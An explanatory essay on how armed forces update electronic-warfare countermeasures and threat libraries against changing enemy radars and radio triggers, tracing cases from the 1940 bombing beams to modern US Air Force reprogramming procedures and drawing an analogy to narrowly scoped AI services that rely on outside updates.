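# How armed forces keep countermeasures current against adaptive enemies

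## Countermeasures, threat libraries and what it means to keep pace

Electronic warfare means using radio and radar signals to detect, deceive or block an enemy, and protecting against an enemy who does the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Electronic Warfare* (2012), an American doctrine manual since replaced, divides the field into attack, protection and support. Support means searching for and identifying enemy signals.

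Much countermeasure equipment does one narrow job. A jammer stops an enemy receiver from picking up or understanding the signal meant for it. A radar warning receiver identifies the radars illuminating an aircraft and warns the crew. Both can work well against the signals their builders expected. But an enemy can make either device useless overnight by moving a bomb trigger to a new frequency or changing a missile radar's pulse pattern, and the device usually can't adapt on its own. People have to detect the change, work out an answer and get it onto equipment that may be in a convoy on another continent. The people and laboratories that do this work make up an adaptation organization, and armed forces have relied on such organizations in some form since 1940.

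The record of military countermeasures is relevant to whether narrow AI systems can face adaptive opponents. A fixed-scope AI service is an AI system that does one bounded task and gets its updates from outside. Much like a jammer, it provides protection only as long as people notice what the opponent has changed and send out a fix in time.

### Jammers and the price of not knowing the frequency

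A radar sends out short pulses of radio energy and measures the distance to a target by how long the echo takes to return. A jammer on the target can transmit noise that hides the echo, or send back a false echo with altered timing so that the radar puts the target in the wrong place. *Countermeasures*, a chapter of a naval weapons textbook, explains that a fairly modest transmitter can do this because the jamming travels only from the aircraft to the radar, while the radar's own signal has to travel out and back. Halving the distance makes the jamming four times as strong at the radar, but the echo sixteen times as strong. The jammer therefore has the advantage at long range, but at some closer range the echo "burns through" the noise.

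A jammer's power has an effect only within the band of frequencies the enemy receiver accepts. The textbook's example is a 1,000-watt transmitter, which delivers 100 watts per megahertz over a band 10 megahertz wide but only 10 watts per megahertz over a band of 100 megahertz. A crew that knows the enemy's frequency can use spot jamming, which concentrates the power in a band close to the radar's own. A crew that doesn't know it, or that faces several radars at once, has to use barrage jamming, which covers a wide band, or sweep jamming, which moves back and forth across one. Aircraft can carry only so much transmitter, so good information about the enemy's frequency is as useful as a great deal of extra power. The enemy can respond by spreading its radars over widely separated frequencies, or by building a radar that can change frequency when it is spot-jammed.

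The same arithmetic applies to a jammer on a truck that protects a convoy from radio-controlled IEDs (improvised explosive devices, homemade bombs often placed at a roadside). Its loadset, the file of frequencies and responses, directs its power to the frequencies on which the triggers receive their command. The file can't list every frequency, because the power would be spread too thin and friendly radios need some of those frequencies too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore have their staffs keep a list of frequencies that jammers should leave alone, including distress channels, channels friendly units are using, and enemy channels that intelligence staff would rather overhear than block. Self-protection overrides these restrictions. A line added to a loadset in a hurry can cut off a patrol's own radio, which is one reason updates need checking before they go out.

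### A library match, worked through

Identifying enemy radars was "largely a memory game" for most of its history, according to *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organization RAND for the US Air Force. The receiver reduces each burst of energy to a few numbers and compares them with a threat library, a stored list that identifies known signals and often gives the response to each. Intelligence analysts build the list from earlier encounters. An aircraft carries the library and settings for its type in a loadable file called the mission data file.

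*WVEmbs with its Masking* (2025), a paper on sorting radar signals, lists the usual measurements for a single pulse: time of arrival, radio frequency, width (how long the pulse lasts), amplitude and direction. The pulse repetition interval, the time from one pulse to the next, is calculated by subtracting successive arrival times. This is easy when one radar is transmitting but harder with two, because their pulses are mixed together. If one radar sends a pulse every 490 microseconds, and another, starting 100 microseconds later, sends one every 640, pulses arrive at 0, 100, 490, 740, 980 and 1,380 microseconds. The gaps are 100, 390, 250, 240 and 400, and neither true interval is among them. The receiver has to sort the pulses by source first, and direction gives little help when the two radars are close together.

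Assume the sorting has worked. An invented library with three entries might look like this:

| Entry | Frequency (gigahertz) | Pulse repetition interval (microseconds) | Pulse width (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile radar | 9.0–9.3 | 480–520 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Gun radar | 9.2–9.6 | 500–560 | 0.5–0.9 |
| Ship's navigation radar | 9.0–9.5 | 600–680 | 0.3–0.8 |

A signal arrives at 9.05 gigahertz, with a pulse interval of 490 microseconds and a pulse width of 0.5 microseconds. All three measurements match the missile radar. The signal doesn't match the gun radar on frequency or interval, or the navigation radar on interval. The crew gets a correct missile warning.

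The next signal, at 9.25 gigahertz, 510 microseconds and 0.55 microseconds, falls inside every window for both the missile radar and the gun radar. The receiver is working correctly, but the two radars' entries overlap.

Now the enemy's technicians change only the missile radar's pulse interval, to 700 microseconds. The receiver measures the new interval, a frequency of 9.05 gigahertz and a pulse width of 0.5 microseconds, and no library entry matches all three. The frequency and width fit the harmless navigation radar as well as they fit the missile radar. Vedula and colleagues write that operators traditionally recorded such partial or missing matches for further analysis, which helps the next crew but not the current one.

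The repair also takes some judgement. Stretching the missile radar's interval window to 480–720 would catch the new signal, but it would also cover the navigation radar's whole range, so every passing ship would set off a missile warning. An analyst can avoid this by adding a second entry for the missile radar with an interval of 690–710, if there are enough intercepts to be confident that the enemy is using 700 and won't drift to 670.

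Real receivers have faced a worse version of the overlap problem. *EW Tutorial*, an online introduction, reproduces an early report from Dalmo Victor, a pioneer of digital warning receivers. To save hardware, the design measured frequency only by broad band and pulse width only as long or short. It therefore identified radars mostly by pulse rate (the inverse of the interval), which different radars often share. Further clues can break a tie. If the receiver also detects the radio link that steers a missile, the signal is from the missile radar, although the missile may already be in the air by then. Where a tie remains, the screen alternates between the candidate symbols and the crew decides.

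For decades this method worked tolerably well because radars were hard to change. As *EW Tutorial* explains, the high-powered transmitter in a traditional radar is a resonant cavity, and its physical size largely determines its frequency. Operators could shift the frequency slightly, but doing so reduced the power. Radars that generate their waveforms in software can vary them far more, and Vedula and colleagues warn that such radars can produce signals nobody has seen before and switch rapidly among them.

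### From a strange signal to a new file

Reprogramming means changing a device's data, software or settings to meet a changed threat. Someone first notices the change and judges whether it matters. Specialists then choose, build and test a response, which has to be delivered and loaded onto every device that needs it. *Army Reprogramming Analysis Team* (Fox, 2024) describes a US Army office of about 183 people that does this for helicopters and for a vehicle jammer known as the Duke. Soldiers using the new software report anything odd, and their reports can start the process again.

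Noticing a change is hard because the unexplained signal at 700 microseconds might be a new mode, a faulty radar, or an error in the equipment that recorded it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rate checking between these possibilities as the most important step in establishing what the threat is. An organization that skips it will fill its library with threats that don't exist. The next step is to judge the change's effect, which sometimes shows that the library needs no update. If the enemy had moved the interval from 490 to 515 microseconds, for example, the old entry would still have caught it.

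Forces can respond at several levels, which differ greatly in speed. A change of tactics needs no new file. Pilots can fly around the radar tonight, though they lose some freedom of movement. A change of data adds or corrects an entry, as in the example above. A change of software rewrites the code that reads the entries. It becomes necessary when the data format cannot describe what the enemy is now doing, such as when a radar starts to step through a pattern of intervals and the code can store only a single range. New hardware is the last resort, for instance when the enemy transmits on frequencies that the antenna and receiver cannot pick up.

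Routine changes to an aircraft's code take up to two years to reach the fleet, according to Vedula and colleagues, so it is tempting to fix everything by changing the data instead. Programmers told the researchers that they sometimes write data entries that make the old code behave correctly until the real fix arrives. This is sensible under pressure, but the leftover entries may clash with the next version of the software.

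### Three tests of keeping pace

Whether an adaptation organization keeps pace with its enemy depends partly on speed. Turnaround time is the time from an enemy change to a working update loaded on equipment in the field. The enemy change interval is the time between successive enemy changes that defeat the current countermeasure. If turnaround time is much shorter than the enemy change interval, the force has working protection most of the time.

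Speed alone can mislead, since a quick update may be a poor one. It therefore makes sense to also track the enemy's success rate, meaning the share of attacks that do the intended harm. A falling rate is a good sign for the defence as a whole, but it doesn't show which part of the defence caused the fall, because thicker armour or better-trained patrols would lower it too. The rate can also fall while the harm stays level. If 30 of 100 bombs cause casualties one year and 30 of 300 do the next, the rate drops from 30% to 10%, although the number of bombs causing casualties hasn't changed.

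Displacement is the enemy's move to a different method after a countermeasure blocks the first. Suppose a jammer defeats every radio trigger and the bombers give up radio. The jammer's value then depends on whether the replacement leaves them worse off. The test of speed doesn't measure this, because the jammer passes it perfectly once there are no new frequencies to chase. Bombers who switch to a buried wire have to dig it in and wait at the other end, where a patrol may find them. The defender gains from this even if bombs keep going off. If the bombers switch to something no harder or riskier to use and just as deadly, the jammer has only delayed them for as long as the switch took.

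### The protected share of time

The comparison of speeds reduces to a simple formula. Let the enemy make a change every *E* days, and let a working update take *L* days to arrive. After each change the force is exposed for *L* days and then protected until the next change, which is *E* − *L* days. Dividing by the length of the cycle gives the protected share of time:

*P* = 1 − *L*/*E*, or zero when *L* exceeds *E*.

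If a force takes 21 days to update its countermeasures and the enemy changes its settings every 60 days, the force has working protection for 39 of every 60 days, or 65% of the time. If the enemy starts changing them every 14 days, that share drops to zero, even if the force is working at full capacity, because each update arrives a week after the enemy has abandoned the setting it was meant to defeat.

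An update also protects only the units that load it. If 80% of them do, the 65% becomes 52%. To get back to 65% without getting more units to load the update, the laboratory would have to cut its turnaround from 21 days to about 11. Vedula and colleagues interviewed specialists who said that units ordinarily take 72 hours to load an update, but that in the worst case a unit takes 18 months or never loads it.

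The formula assumes that each enemy change defeats the old setting completely and that each update fully restores protection. The true figure is higher if some of the old protection survives a change, and lower if the update is only a partial fix. The formula also assumes that enemy changes come at regular intervals. If they come alternately after 4 and 24 days, the average interval is still 14 days, but a 21-day turnaround gives three protected days in every 28, or about 11%, instead of zero.

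How short *L* must be depends on the opponent. Vedula and colleagues estimate that updates may take a year or more for slowly changing, low-priority threats that analysts study in peacetime, but must arrive within weeks to months for priority threats. Direct support of combat missions requires updates within hours or days, even against weaker opponents, and for the most adaptable radars they put the limit at a few minutes. Cutting turnaround from three weeks to three days would be a remarkable organizational achievement, but *P* would still be zero against those radars.

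The share of time that protection works can also differ from the share of attacks it stops, because an enemy who knows that protection is weakest in the first weeks after a change will try to strike then. If half the attacks in a 60-day cycle fall within the 21 exposed days, protection that works 65% of the time is working for only half of the attacks. Armed forces plan for this by keeping wartime reserve modes, which are ways of operating a radar or radio that they hide in peacetime so that no library contains them. The obvious time to switch one on is the start of a war, when the other side has had no chance to record it.

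## Countermeasures that needed new hardware, 1940 to 1973

Before the 1970s, few countermeasures could be updated by replacing a file. A jammer's circuits largely determined its frequencies and the tone it transmitted, so responding to an enemy change could mean designing, building and fitting new equipment. Intelligence and production could each add months to the turnaround time.

### The bombing beams of 1940

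In June 1940 a British aircraft picked up signals from Knickebein, a German radio system that guided bombers to their targets at night. Alfred Price, a historian and former RAF electronics officer, describes the system in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). A transmitter sent Morse dots along one beam and dashes along another that partly overlapped it. The pilot heard a steady note in the overlap, a lane 0.3 degrees wide. He followed this lane until it crossed a second transmitter's lane, where he dropped his bombs.

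The German bombers seemed to carry no equipment for receiving the Knickebein beams. According to HistoryNet, the British scientist Reginald Jones found a clue in the equipment list of a captured Heinkel bomber, which included a receiver for landing in darkness. Secretly recorded conversations among German prisoners also pointed to the landing receiver, according to another HistoryNet article. The receiver could pick up Knickebein as well.

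Churchill ordered a jamming unit, and No. 80 Wing was ready to operate two months later. Engineers made its first jammers by converting hospital diathermy sets, which warm tissue with radio waves, to transmit about 150 watts. A purpose-built 500-watt jammer followed. It broadcast extra dashes on the German frequencies so that a pilot in the correct lane would keep hearing dashes.

Knickebein soon fell into disuse, which the official British account attributed to the jamming. But German crews told Price that they could usually hear the beam through it. This is unsurprising, since the jammers spread their power in all directions while Knickebein concentrated its 500 watts with an aerial 315 feet across. The crews did learn from the jamming that the British knew where the beams ran, and most refused to fly along a line where night fighters might be waiting. The RAF had tried stationing fighters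 along the beams a few times, without success.

That autumn British intelligence learned, partly from decrypted messages, that one German unit had a more accurate system called X-Gerät. It used frequencies of 66 to 75 megahertz, about twice those of Knickebein, so the British needed a new jammer. The first few entered service by mid-November. On the night of 14 November the unit led a raid on Coventry that killed more than 500 people. One of the new jammers was on the bombers' approach but had no effect. It probably transmitted on the right radio frequency, but it used a 1,500-hertz tone, as for Knickebein, and filters in the X-Gerät receivers could separate that from the real signal's 2,000-hertz tone. Hackaday's *Beeping the Enemy into Submission* (2018) traces the error to a wrong measurement of the German tone.

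Intelligence officers found the fault when they examined a captured receiver, and engineers corrected the jammers at top priority. No later raid did such concentrated damage to a British city, so the correction seemed to have worked, and Price wrote that it had until he attended a reunion of the German unit. None of the half-dozen radio operators he asked could remember hearing British dashes. Hubert Langerfeld, the officer who had set up the beams, told him that the Germans switched on decoy beams early for the British to jam, and usually turned on the real ones a few minutes before the bombers arrived. Price found only four cases of effective jamming in the unit's raid reports, all between December 1940 and May 1941. He now attributes the destruction of Coventry to a full moon, a clear sky, old timbered buildings and weak defences, a combination that later raids lacked.

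Wartime analysts had been more confident. Ghost Bombers, a website on the German beam raids, quotes an assessment that the defeat of Knickebein forced the Germans to change from accurate blind bombing to fire-raising, beginning with Coventry. If that is right, the countermeasure displaced the threat but left the people being bombed no better off. An official despatch in The Gazette called the Germans' ability to find their targets in wintry conditions that season "disturbing".

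### Window and the year before Hamburg

Window was the British name for strips of metal foil that aircraft dropped to fill radar screens with false echoes. 2,000 strips looked like one heavy bomber to the German radars that directed guns and searchlights. Both sides had the idea but held it back for fear that the other would copy it. Jack Furner, a bomber navigator at the time, told a Royal Air Force Historical Society seminar that the argument had delayed British use for about a year. Fighter Command objected until it saw evidence that its new night-fighter radar could tell foil from aircraft.

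The RAF first used Window on 24 July 1943, in a raid on Hamburg. Bomber losses had been averaging about 5% a raid. That night the RAF lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5%, and it lost 17 and 27 on the next two raids. It sent 700 to 800 bombers on each raid, so at the old rate it would have lost about 112 over the three nights instead of 56.

The Germans recovered without waiting for new radar. Operators learned to pick out the aircraft by their speed, and controllers let fighters hunt more freely instead of steering each one to its target. Engineers also modified the gun-laying radars. The RAF lost 40 of 600 bombers, nearly 7%, in the August raid on Peenemünde, and about 600 in 10,000 sorties against Berlin that winter. Those targets differed from Hamburg, and losses might have been worse without the foil, which the RAF used until the end of the war. Still, the foil's large advantage lasted about a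 month, after the British had spent a year deciding whether to use it.

### Radar against submarines

Most German submarines in the Atlantic sailed from French ports and had to cross the Bay of Biscay, where British aircraft searched for them with radar. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, tracked this contest month by month. Both had worked for the US Navy's wartime operations research group, which used scientific methods to study how weapons performed in service. They needed a measure that would stay comparable when the number of aircraft or submarines changed, and used the operational sweep rate:

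*Q* = (*C* × *A*) / (*T* × *N*)

Here *C* is the number of sightings, *A* the area searched in square miles, *T* the hours flown and *N* the estimated number of submarines in the area. The result is the area that one aircraft effectively sweeps in an hour. In theory, an aircraft flying at 150 knots with a view of 10 miles to either side sweeps 3,000 square miles an hour. In early 1942 the actual figure over the Bay was about 300. Morse and Kimball attribute a factor of five in this shortfall to submarines that stayed under water by day, when most aircraft flew, and perhaps another factor of two to tired lookouts.

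In the summer of 1942 the Germans rushed out Metox, a receiver that detected an approaching aircraft's radar in time for a submarine to dive. The sweep rate, the area an aircraft effectively searched per hour, fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. With 20 submarines in the Bay of Biscay's 130,000 square miles, a drop from 300 to 60 square miles an hour would increase the average flying time per sighting from about 22 hours to about 108.

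The British responded with radar that used a wavelength of 10 centimetres, which Metox could not detect. Squadrons began to receive it at the start of 1943, and by midsummer the sweep rate had returned to its level of a year earlier.

The Germans knew the aircraft had something new but guessed wrong about what it was. They suspected infrared detectors and experimented with special paint. Then they decided that aircraft were homing on signals that leaked from Metox, so they banned it and issued replacements that leaked less but covered the same wrong wavelengths. Yet the German air force had captured a 10-centimetre set at Rotterdam in March 1943, and its scientists soon understood it. The news reached the navy only in September. Effective receivers came into service in April 1944, after another six months of development. Elsewhere in the book Morse and Kimball date the first such receivers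 to the autumn of 1943, so cruder sets may have arrived sooner. By then the sweep rate had fallen again, partly because submarines had orders to stay submerged in the Bay, which protected them but slowed them and limited what they could see.

The Germans moved much faster when they had prompter intelligence. They recovered equipment for a still shorter wavelength from an aircraft shot down over Berlin in January 1944, assumed that search aircraft would use it too, and were fitting submarines with receivers for it by late spring. The Allies had similar success against Germany's acoustic torpedo, which steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. An American laboratory built a working imitation from spies' reports and prisoners' descriptions, and the navy used it to test a noisemaker that ships could tow as a decoy. Most of this work was complete before the torpedo appeared. The torpedo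 sank a few destroyers before they received noisemakers, but it hit none that was towing one as instructed.

### When to answer a countermeasure

Allied crews also made the opposite mistake and reacted too soon. When reports of the new German receiver arrived in December 1943, several squadrons switched off their radar. Morse and Kimball estimate that this reduced the aircraft's effectiveness by a factor of two or three, while the receiver was of little use to the submarines.

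They recommend continuous trials instead. For example, an air force may suspect that the enemy is jamming its guided missiles, and have an anti-jamming device that sometimes breaks down. It should fire some missiles with the device and some without, and compare the share that hit. If the results leave less than about one chance in ten that the plain missile is better, about one firing in eleven should still use the plain missile, because the enemy may change again. If the evidence is weaker, the air force should fire the option that looks better twice as often as the other. A reliable answer needs many firings, but results from before and after an enemy change shouldn't be combined.

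A different problem arises when both sides already have their equipment and can switch it on or off at will. Suppose the defender scores 2 if neither side uses its device, 0 if only the enemy does, 3 if both do, and 1 if only the defender does. The enemy can exploit any fixed choice, and reacting quickly is of little use to a side whose choices follow a pattern. If the defender uses its device half the time at random, its average score is 1.5 whatever the enemy does. The enemy can hold the defender to 1.5 by using its own device at random a quarter of the time. Morse and Kimball apply this game-theory reasoning to cases where each side knows what the other can do.

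### Jamming pods over North Vietnam

An SA-2, a Soviet missile that a ground radar steered to its target, first shot down an American aircraft over North Vietnam on 24 July 1965, according to Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official US Air Force history. The United States already knew of the missile, which had brought down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960. The Air Force had been working since 1959 on a jamming pod that a fighter could carry under its wing.

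The first version of the pod, the QRC-160-1, was named after the Air Force's "quick reaction capability" program for buying equipment quickly. It reached Southeast Asia in the spring of 1965 and failed. Its internal parts could not withstand high-speed flight, and its shape twisted the aircraft's wing tips. Tests of a stronger version began in January 1966, and a combat trial with 25 pods followed that September. The pods became standard early in 1967, about 18 months after the first loss. Another official U.S. Air Force history covers how the service had to change its funding and organization of research for the war between 1965 and 1967.

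The pods transmitted noise across the missile radar's band. Four aircraft flying some distance apart made a broad patch of noise, and the radar could not measure their range or direction accurately until they came within 8 to 10 nautical miles. Before the trial, the North Vietnamese had shot down one aircraft for every 35 missiles they launched, and afterwards one for every 60. In the same region, aircraft without pods were lost at four times the rate of aircraft with them. Nalty calls that comparison far from conclusive, because targets, weather and the crews' experience also varied.

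Much of the pods' benefit may have come from keeping aircraft away from guns that the pods did not jam. Pilots had been flying low to avoid missiles, and light and medium guns accounted for 90% of losses between March and December 1965. With pods, aircraft could approach at 12,000 to 15,000 feet, above most of that fire. But they had to hold formation to stay protected, which hampered dive-bombing. The pods were of little use to the small, constantly turning groups that hunted missile radars. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *ALQ-71 Electronic Countermeasures (ECM) Pod*, most of those crews carried them under orders and never switched them on.

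In November 1967 missiles shot down eight aircraft in four days. Investigators found that some radars had moved to a slightly lower frequency, just outside the pods' jamming noise, and that aircraft were bunching together, which gave the missile crews a compact source to aim at. Orders went out at once to spread the formations and retune the pods. Ground crews could retune them with controls on the casing. From December some pods jammed the beacon that the radar used to track its own missile. Nalty records that by April 1968 missile crews had fired about 495 missiles at the radar-hunting aircraft and hit three, two of which had been jamming the wrong signal.

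### The SA-6 in October 1973

Israel entered the 1973 war with countermeasures against the SA-2 and SA-3 that had taken years to develop. It had none against the newer SA-6, according to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975). The evidence on why is weak. It comes from a post on SimHQ, a flight-simulation forum, which says that the SA-6's signals lay outside the band covered by Israel's ALR-36 warning receiver, and that too little was known about the missile's frequencies before the war. Pilots therefore had trouble detecting a launch and even more trouble jamming the missile. This explanation fits the CIA's account, and the SA-6 had never been in combat before.

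Army Aviation's *Arab Ace in the Recent 20 Day War*, an early magazine report, said Israel lost twice as many aircraft as in 1967, about 90% of them to ground fire. It rated the SA-6 the most potent weapon and credited the older missiles with few kills, which suggests that the prepared countermeasures were working. Israel flew so many more sorties than in 1967 that its loss rate fell from about four aircraft per hundred sorties to about one. But the loss rate leaves out most of the harm, since the CIA found that the Arab defences succeeded mainly by disrupting attacks. It also found that the Israeli air force was "almost invisible" to its own troops on the Golan Heights because it was trying to avoid the missiles. The CIA judged that electronic warfare made no major difference to the war's outcome.

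The Israeli navy did better in the 1973 war. It had already seen the threat in action and had time to build countermeasures. In 1967 Egyptian boats had sunk one of its destroyers, hitting it with three of four Styx missiles. Over the next six years the navy acquired small, fast boats with receivers that detected the Styx boats' search radar, and rockets that scattered chaff, the later name for Window. Crews practised turning towards an incoming missile to present the smallest echo. In 1973 Arab boats fired about 50 missiles and hit nothing, partly because they fired at maximum range.

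### Late intelligence and late production

Admiral Ernest King, who headed the US Navy, fairly described a mixed record when he wrote in 1945 that operations research had sped up the Navy's reactions "in several critical cases".

| Case | Main cause of delay | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| British jamming of Knickebein | Setting up a new unit | 2 months |
| British jamming of X-Gerät | Intelligence | Wrong tone until after Coventry |
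| British use of Window | Decision to use it | About a year |
| German receiver for 10-centimetre radar | Intelligence, then production | Up to 15 months |
| American pods against the SA-2 | Production | About 18 months |
| Israeli countermeasures to the SA-6 | Intelligence | None ready when war began |

Late production was harmful, but a force that understood the threat could change its tactics while it waited, as American pilots did by flying low. Late intelligence also wasted production, as when German engineers spent much of 1943 on paint and receivers that could not have helped.

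The Bay of Biscay allows a rough test of the formula for the protected share of time. Metox took effect around August 1942, and the sweep rate fell for the second time about 13 months later. If British turnaround ended when the first 10-centimetre sets arrived, after about five months, the aircraft had a working counter to Metox for 62% of that 13-month cycle. If it ended only when the sweep rate had fully recovered, after about ten months, the share was 23%. The true share is somewhere between these figures, and much of the difference comes from the time it took to equip the squadrons.

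Adjustable equipment could have removed some of these delays. The pods needed only retuning in November 1967, whereas the Coventry jammers had a fault in their construction. Vedula and colleagues date loadable mission data to the mid-1960s, before the SA-6 shock that is often credited with leading air forces to reprogrammable equipment. Loading new data was quicker than changing software, which technicians had to burn into permanent memory chips. The 1973 war may have strengthened the case for reprogrammable equipment, but if the SA-6 really did transmit outside the receiver's band, no new library entry would have helped.

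## Reprogrammable threat libraries and the organization behind them, 1970s to 2001

In July 1973, three months before the SA-6 surprised Israel, a Californian company called Applied Technology completed a small electronic warfare computer that a squadron could reprogram with flight-line equipment. *The Radar Warning Story*, a history by the company's later owner, Litton, gives cost as a major motive. Engineers had realized that cheap memory could replace an improved circuit board if the processor was fast enough.

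### From circuit boards to files

The warning receivers that American aircraft first carried over North Vietnam had analog circuits, so technicians had to alter each set to deal with a new signal. According to Litton's history, the company's representatives sometimes began installing a change within 72 hours of a request from Da Nang air base. But someone had to repeat the work on every aircraft. Digital circuits alone didn't remove the need for this work. The US Navy's ALR-45 entered service in 1970 with a hardwired digital processor, according to Military Periscope's *AN/ALR-45*, so much of its logic was fixed in the wiring.

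According to Litton, the US Air Force's ALR-46 was the first digital receiver in service that ran on software. The Federation of American Scientists says the ALR-69 followed in the mid-1970s and has a threat database that programmers update as new threats appear.

When the threat library is stored as data, a specialist can write an entry once and every unit can load it without changing the device. A mistake in the file spreads just as easily, and two identical receivers can give different warnings if one squadron has missed an update.

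Loading became much faster. In 1980, reprogramming a jamming pod took two and a half hours because ground crews had to take it off the aircraft and carry it to a workshop. By 1991 they could do the job on the aircraft in seven minutes, a general told a symposium quoted in Air Force Magazine's *The Electronic Storm* (1991). For one crew with 24 pods to reload, that cuts the work from 60 hours to less than three. The ALR-80 receiver stores more than 1,800 radar modes in electronically erasable memory, which crews can update on the flight line within 90 seconds, according to Military Periscope's *AN/ALR-80*.

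By then, loading an update took little of the turnaround time. Most of the rest went to detecting what the enemy had changed, writing and testing a response, and getting permission to use it.

### How an update moves through the US Air Force

The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994), an instruction that replaced an older regulation, describes an early form of the American procedure. The Department of the Air Force's manual *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) describes the present form. Real updates are code-named PACER WARE. The 2021 manual divides the work into change detection, impact determination, reprogramming and change delivery. An example of a change that this process would handle is the invented missile radar's shift in pulse interval from 490 to 700 microseconds.

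Detection usually starts when intelligence agencies intercept the radar's signal. A squadron in San Antonio then uses computer models to flag any signal whose measurements fall outside known limits. An interval of 700 microseconds would be flagged, because the library's entry for the missile radar stops at 520. A reprogramming center sends a threat change validation request to intelligence analysts, including those at the National Security Agency. They judge whether the signal is a true mode of the radar and reply with a threat change validation message. The center starts work without waiting for the reply, so it may waste some effort on a faulty radar, but it gains time when the threat is real.

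Pilots can also start the process. A pilot who sees the symbol for a ship's navigation radar just before a missile launch reports it after landing. The wing's electronic warfare officer then sends an operational change request to the major command, the headquarters above the wing, with a copy to the reprogramming center. The command validates the request and assigns the fix to the center.

The center's engineers determine the impact of the change by analysing it and testing the equipment against it in a laboratory. They and the command then choose a response, from doing nothing to buying new hardware. The center sends flying units a system impact message that explains the problem and gives interim advice, such as avoiding the radar. A unit may first learn of the change from this message.

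Two organizations share most of the reprogramming for combat aircraft. A group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida writes the mission data, and an office at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia maintains most of the code that reads it. If new data can't solve a problem, the Eglin group sends the Robins office a software change message. Programmers test their work in the laboratory and, if necessary, in flight. The office then sends units a reprogramming impact message, which explains the consequences of loading or not loading the update, and a maintenance instruction message, which explains how to load it. A code change also needs a formal technical order. A change to mission data alone doesn't count as modifying the aircraft, so it avoids some of the paperwork.

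The center posts the file on a classified network and emails it to units. The major command issues an implementation message, which the manual calls "authorization, not direction, to load software". The commander of the flying unit makes the final decision on whether to load it. Once ground crews have loaded the file, the unit has 72 hours to report this in a unit loading message. The center therefore has little control over when aircraft receive the update, even if it finishes its own work on time.

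In 1994, units normally received updates over AUTODIN, a military message network, with secure telephones, couriers, mail and airlift as alternatives. If a theatre lost contact with the reprogramming centers, its air operations center could respond only with new tactics and with settings that aircrew could change themselves. By 2022, a surveillance aircraft could receive a new file in flight, within hours instead of the usual months, according to *In flight database update is historic first for Air Force* (2022).

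The Army Reprogramming Analysis Team does the corresponding work for the US Army, and Fox traces its history back more than three decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency gives the team a list of the threat systems in a country, and the armed services' own intelligence centers provide measurements of those systems' signals. Programmers then weigh the Army's priorities, soldiers' reports and the limits of the equipment. A convoy in the Middle East and a helicopter in the Pacific face different threats, so the team has to tailor its work to each.

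### The three priorities

Whoever requests a change marks it as emergency, urgent or routine. The categories have changed little since 1994, but the goals have tightened.

| Priority | Typical reason | How the center works | Goal in 1994 | Goal in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | No adequate response to a threat that warrants immediate action, or a risk of death or serious injury | Around the clock until complete, to the exclusion of all other activities | No fixed time | Release within 24 hours of validation, depending on complexity |
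| Urgent | A serious threat to mission effectiveness | Normal duty hours, ahead of everything except emergencies | Completion in 10 days | In the field within 72 hours of validation |
| Routine | Minor errors in equipment that will probably still respond correctly | As part of scheduled work | Next scheduled update | Next scheduled update |

The 2021 manual requires urgent changes to reach the field within 72 hours, but it lets the major command and the reprogramming center negotiate a different timetable for a complex change. Before sending out new mission data for urgent and routine changes, centers check that it works with the equipment ground crews use for loading and testing. In emergencies, they send the data out first and check it afterward.

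The 24-hour and 72-hour goals also run only from the moment someone validates the required change, whereas turnaround time runs from the enemy's change. Suppose it takes ten days to notice the missile radar's new interval and two to validate the need for an update, and units load the file a day after it arrives. Turnaround would be 23 days under the 1994 goal of ten days and 16 days under the 72-hour goal. If the enemy changes something every 60 days, the shorter turnaround raises the protected share of time from 62% to 73%. Cutting detection from ten days to three would achieve the same improvement without faster programming.

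### Rehearsing the process

The Air Force rehearses reprogramming in exercises called SERENE BYTE. The 1994 instruction required a worldwide exercise at least once a year, with smaller ones each quarter that usually focused on getting emergency data to units. Participants in the annual exercise had to record the time between critical steps. The 2021 manual calls only for periodic exercises, preferably as part of larger ones involving several services, and lets unit commanders decline some of them if they report a reason.

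Base rules set deadlines for reprogramming. At Kunsan in South Korea, the 8th Fighter Wing's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming (EWIR)* (2013) requires the command post to check for messages at least every 60 minutes during an exercise. The wing's electronic warfare pilot then briefs the operations commander, who must give approval before anyone touches an aircraft. Maintenance managers must be told of the approval within 30 minutes, and ground crews have two hours from notification to finish the first aircraft. That aircraft could be ready about three and a half hours after a message arrives, plus however long the commander takes to decide. In peacetime the command post checks the inbox only once a day, although the 2021 manual also calls for the centers to telephone about critical messages.

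A unit can do well in such an exercise and still be slow to carry out a real update. The wing's rules note that messages may be a few hours apart in an exercise but several months apart for a routine software upgrade. According to Luke Air Force Base's *Serene Byte/Pacer Ware Procedures* (2024), a unit can report an exercise complete once it has reprogrammed the required number of systems. In a real update, it must also explain why any remaining aircraft lack the new file and say when they will get it.

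Smaller exercises are also much better at testing delivery than detection. If the Kunsan wing receives a ready-made file, meeting its two-hour target doesn't show whether analysts would have noticed the enemy's change. The full exercises include collecting intelligence and evaluating signals, but planners still have to invent the change that everyone is looking for.

### What a new file can't fix

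Reprogramming normally starts with an intercepted signal, but enemies hide their wartime reserve modes until war, so there is no signal to intercept beforehand. In 1994 the Air Force assigned the National Air Intelligence Center to predict these modes and enter its predictions in the database that programmers used. Air commands had to keep their requests for this work up to date. During a war, analysts at the air operations center would look for radars that had switched to their reserve modes.

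Predicting a foreign radar's wartime signals is much easier with the radar itself, because engineers can measure which frequencies and pulse patterns it can produce, including some that its owners never use in peacetime. They still may not know which of these the enemy has chosen for war. If programmers widen a library entry to cover them all, it may also match harmless radars, so they often have to choose between false alarms now and a missed warning on the first day of a war.

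Signals that friend and foe share are even harder to deal with, because better measurements may not help. The 2021 manual sorts data by colour, with red for adversaries, grey for other foreign forces, blue for American forces and white for commercial systems. American equipment sold abroad has its own category, "BLUE gone GRAY". Once it leaves American control, the Air Force has to arrange for intelligence agencies to take over some of the tracking, since the buyer may modify the equipment or use it differently.

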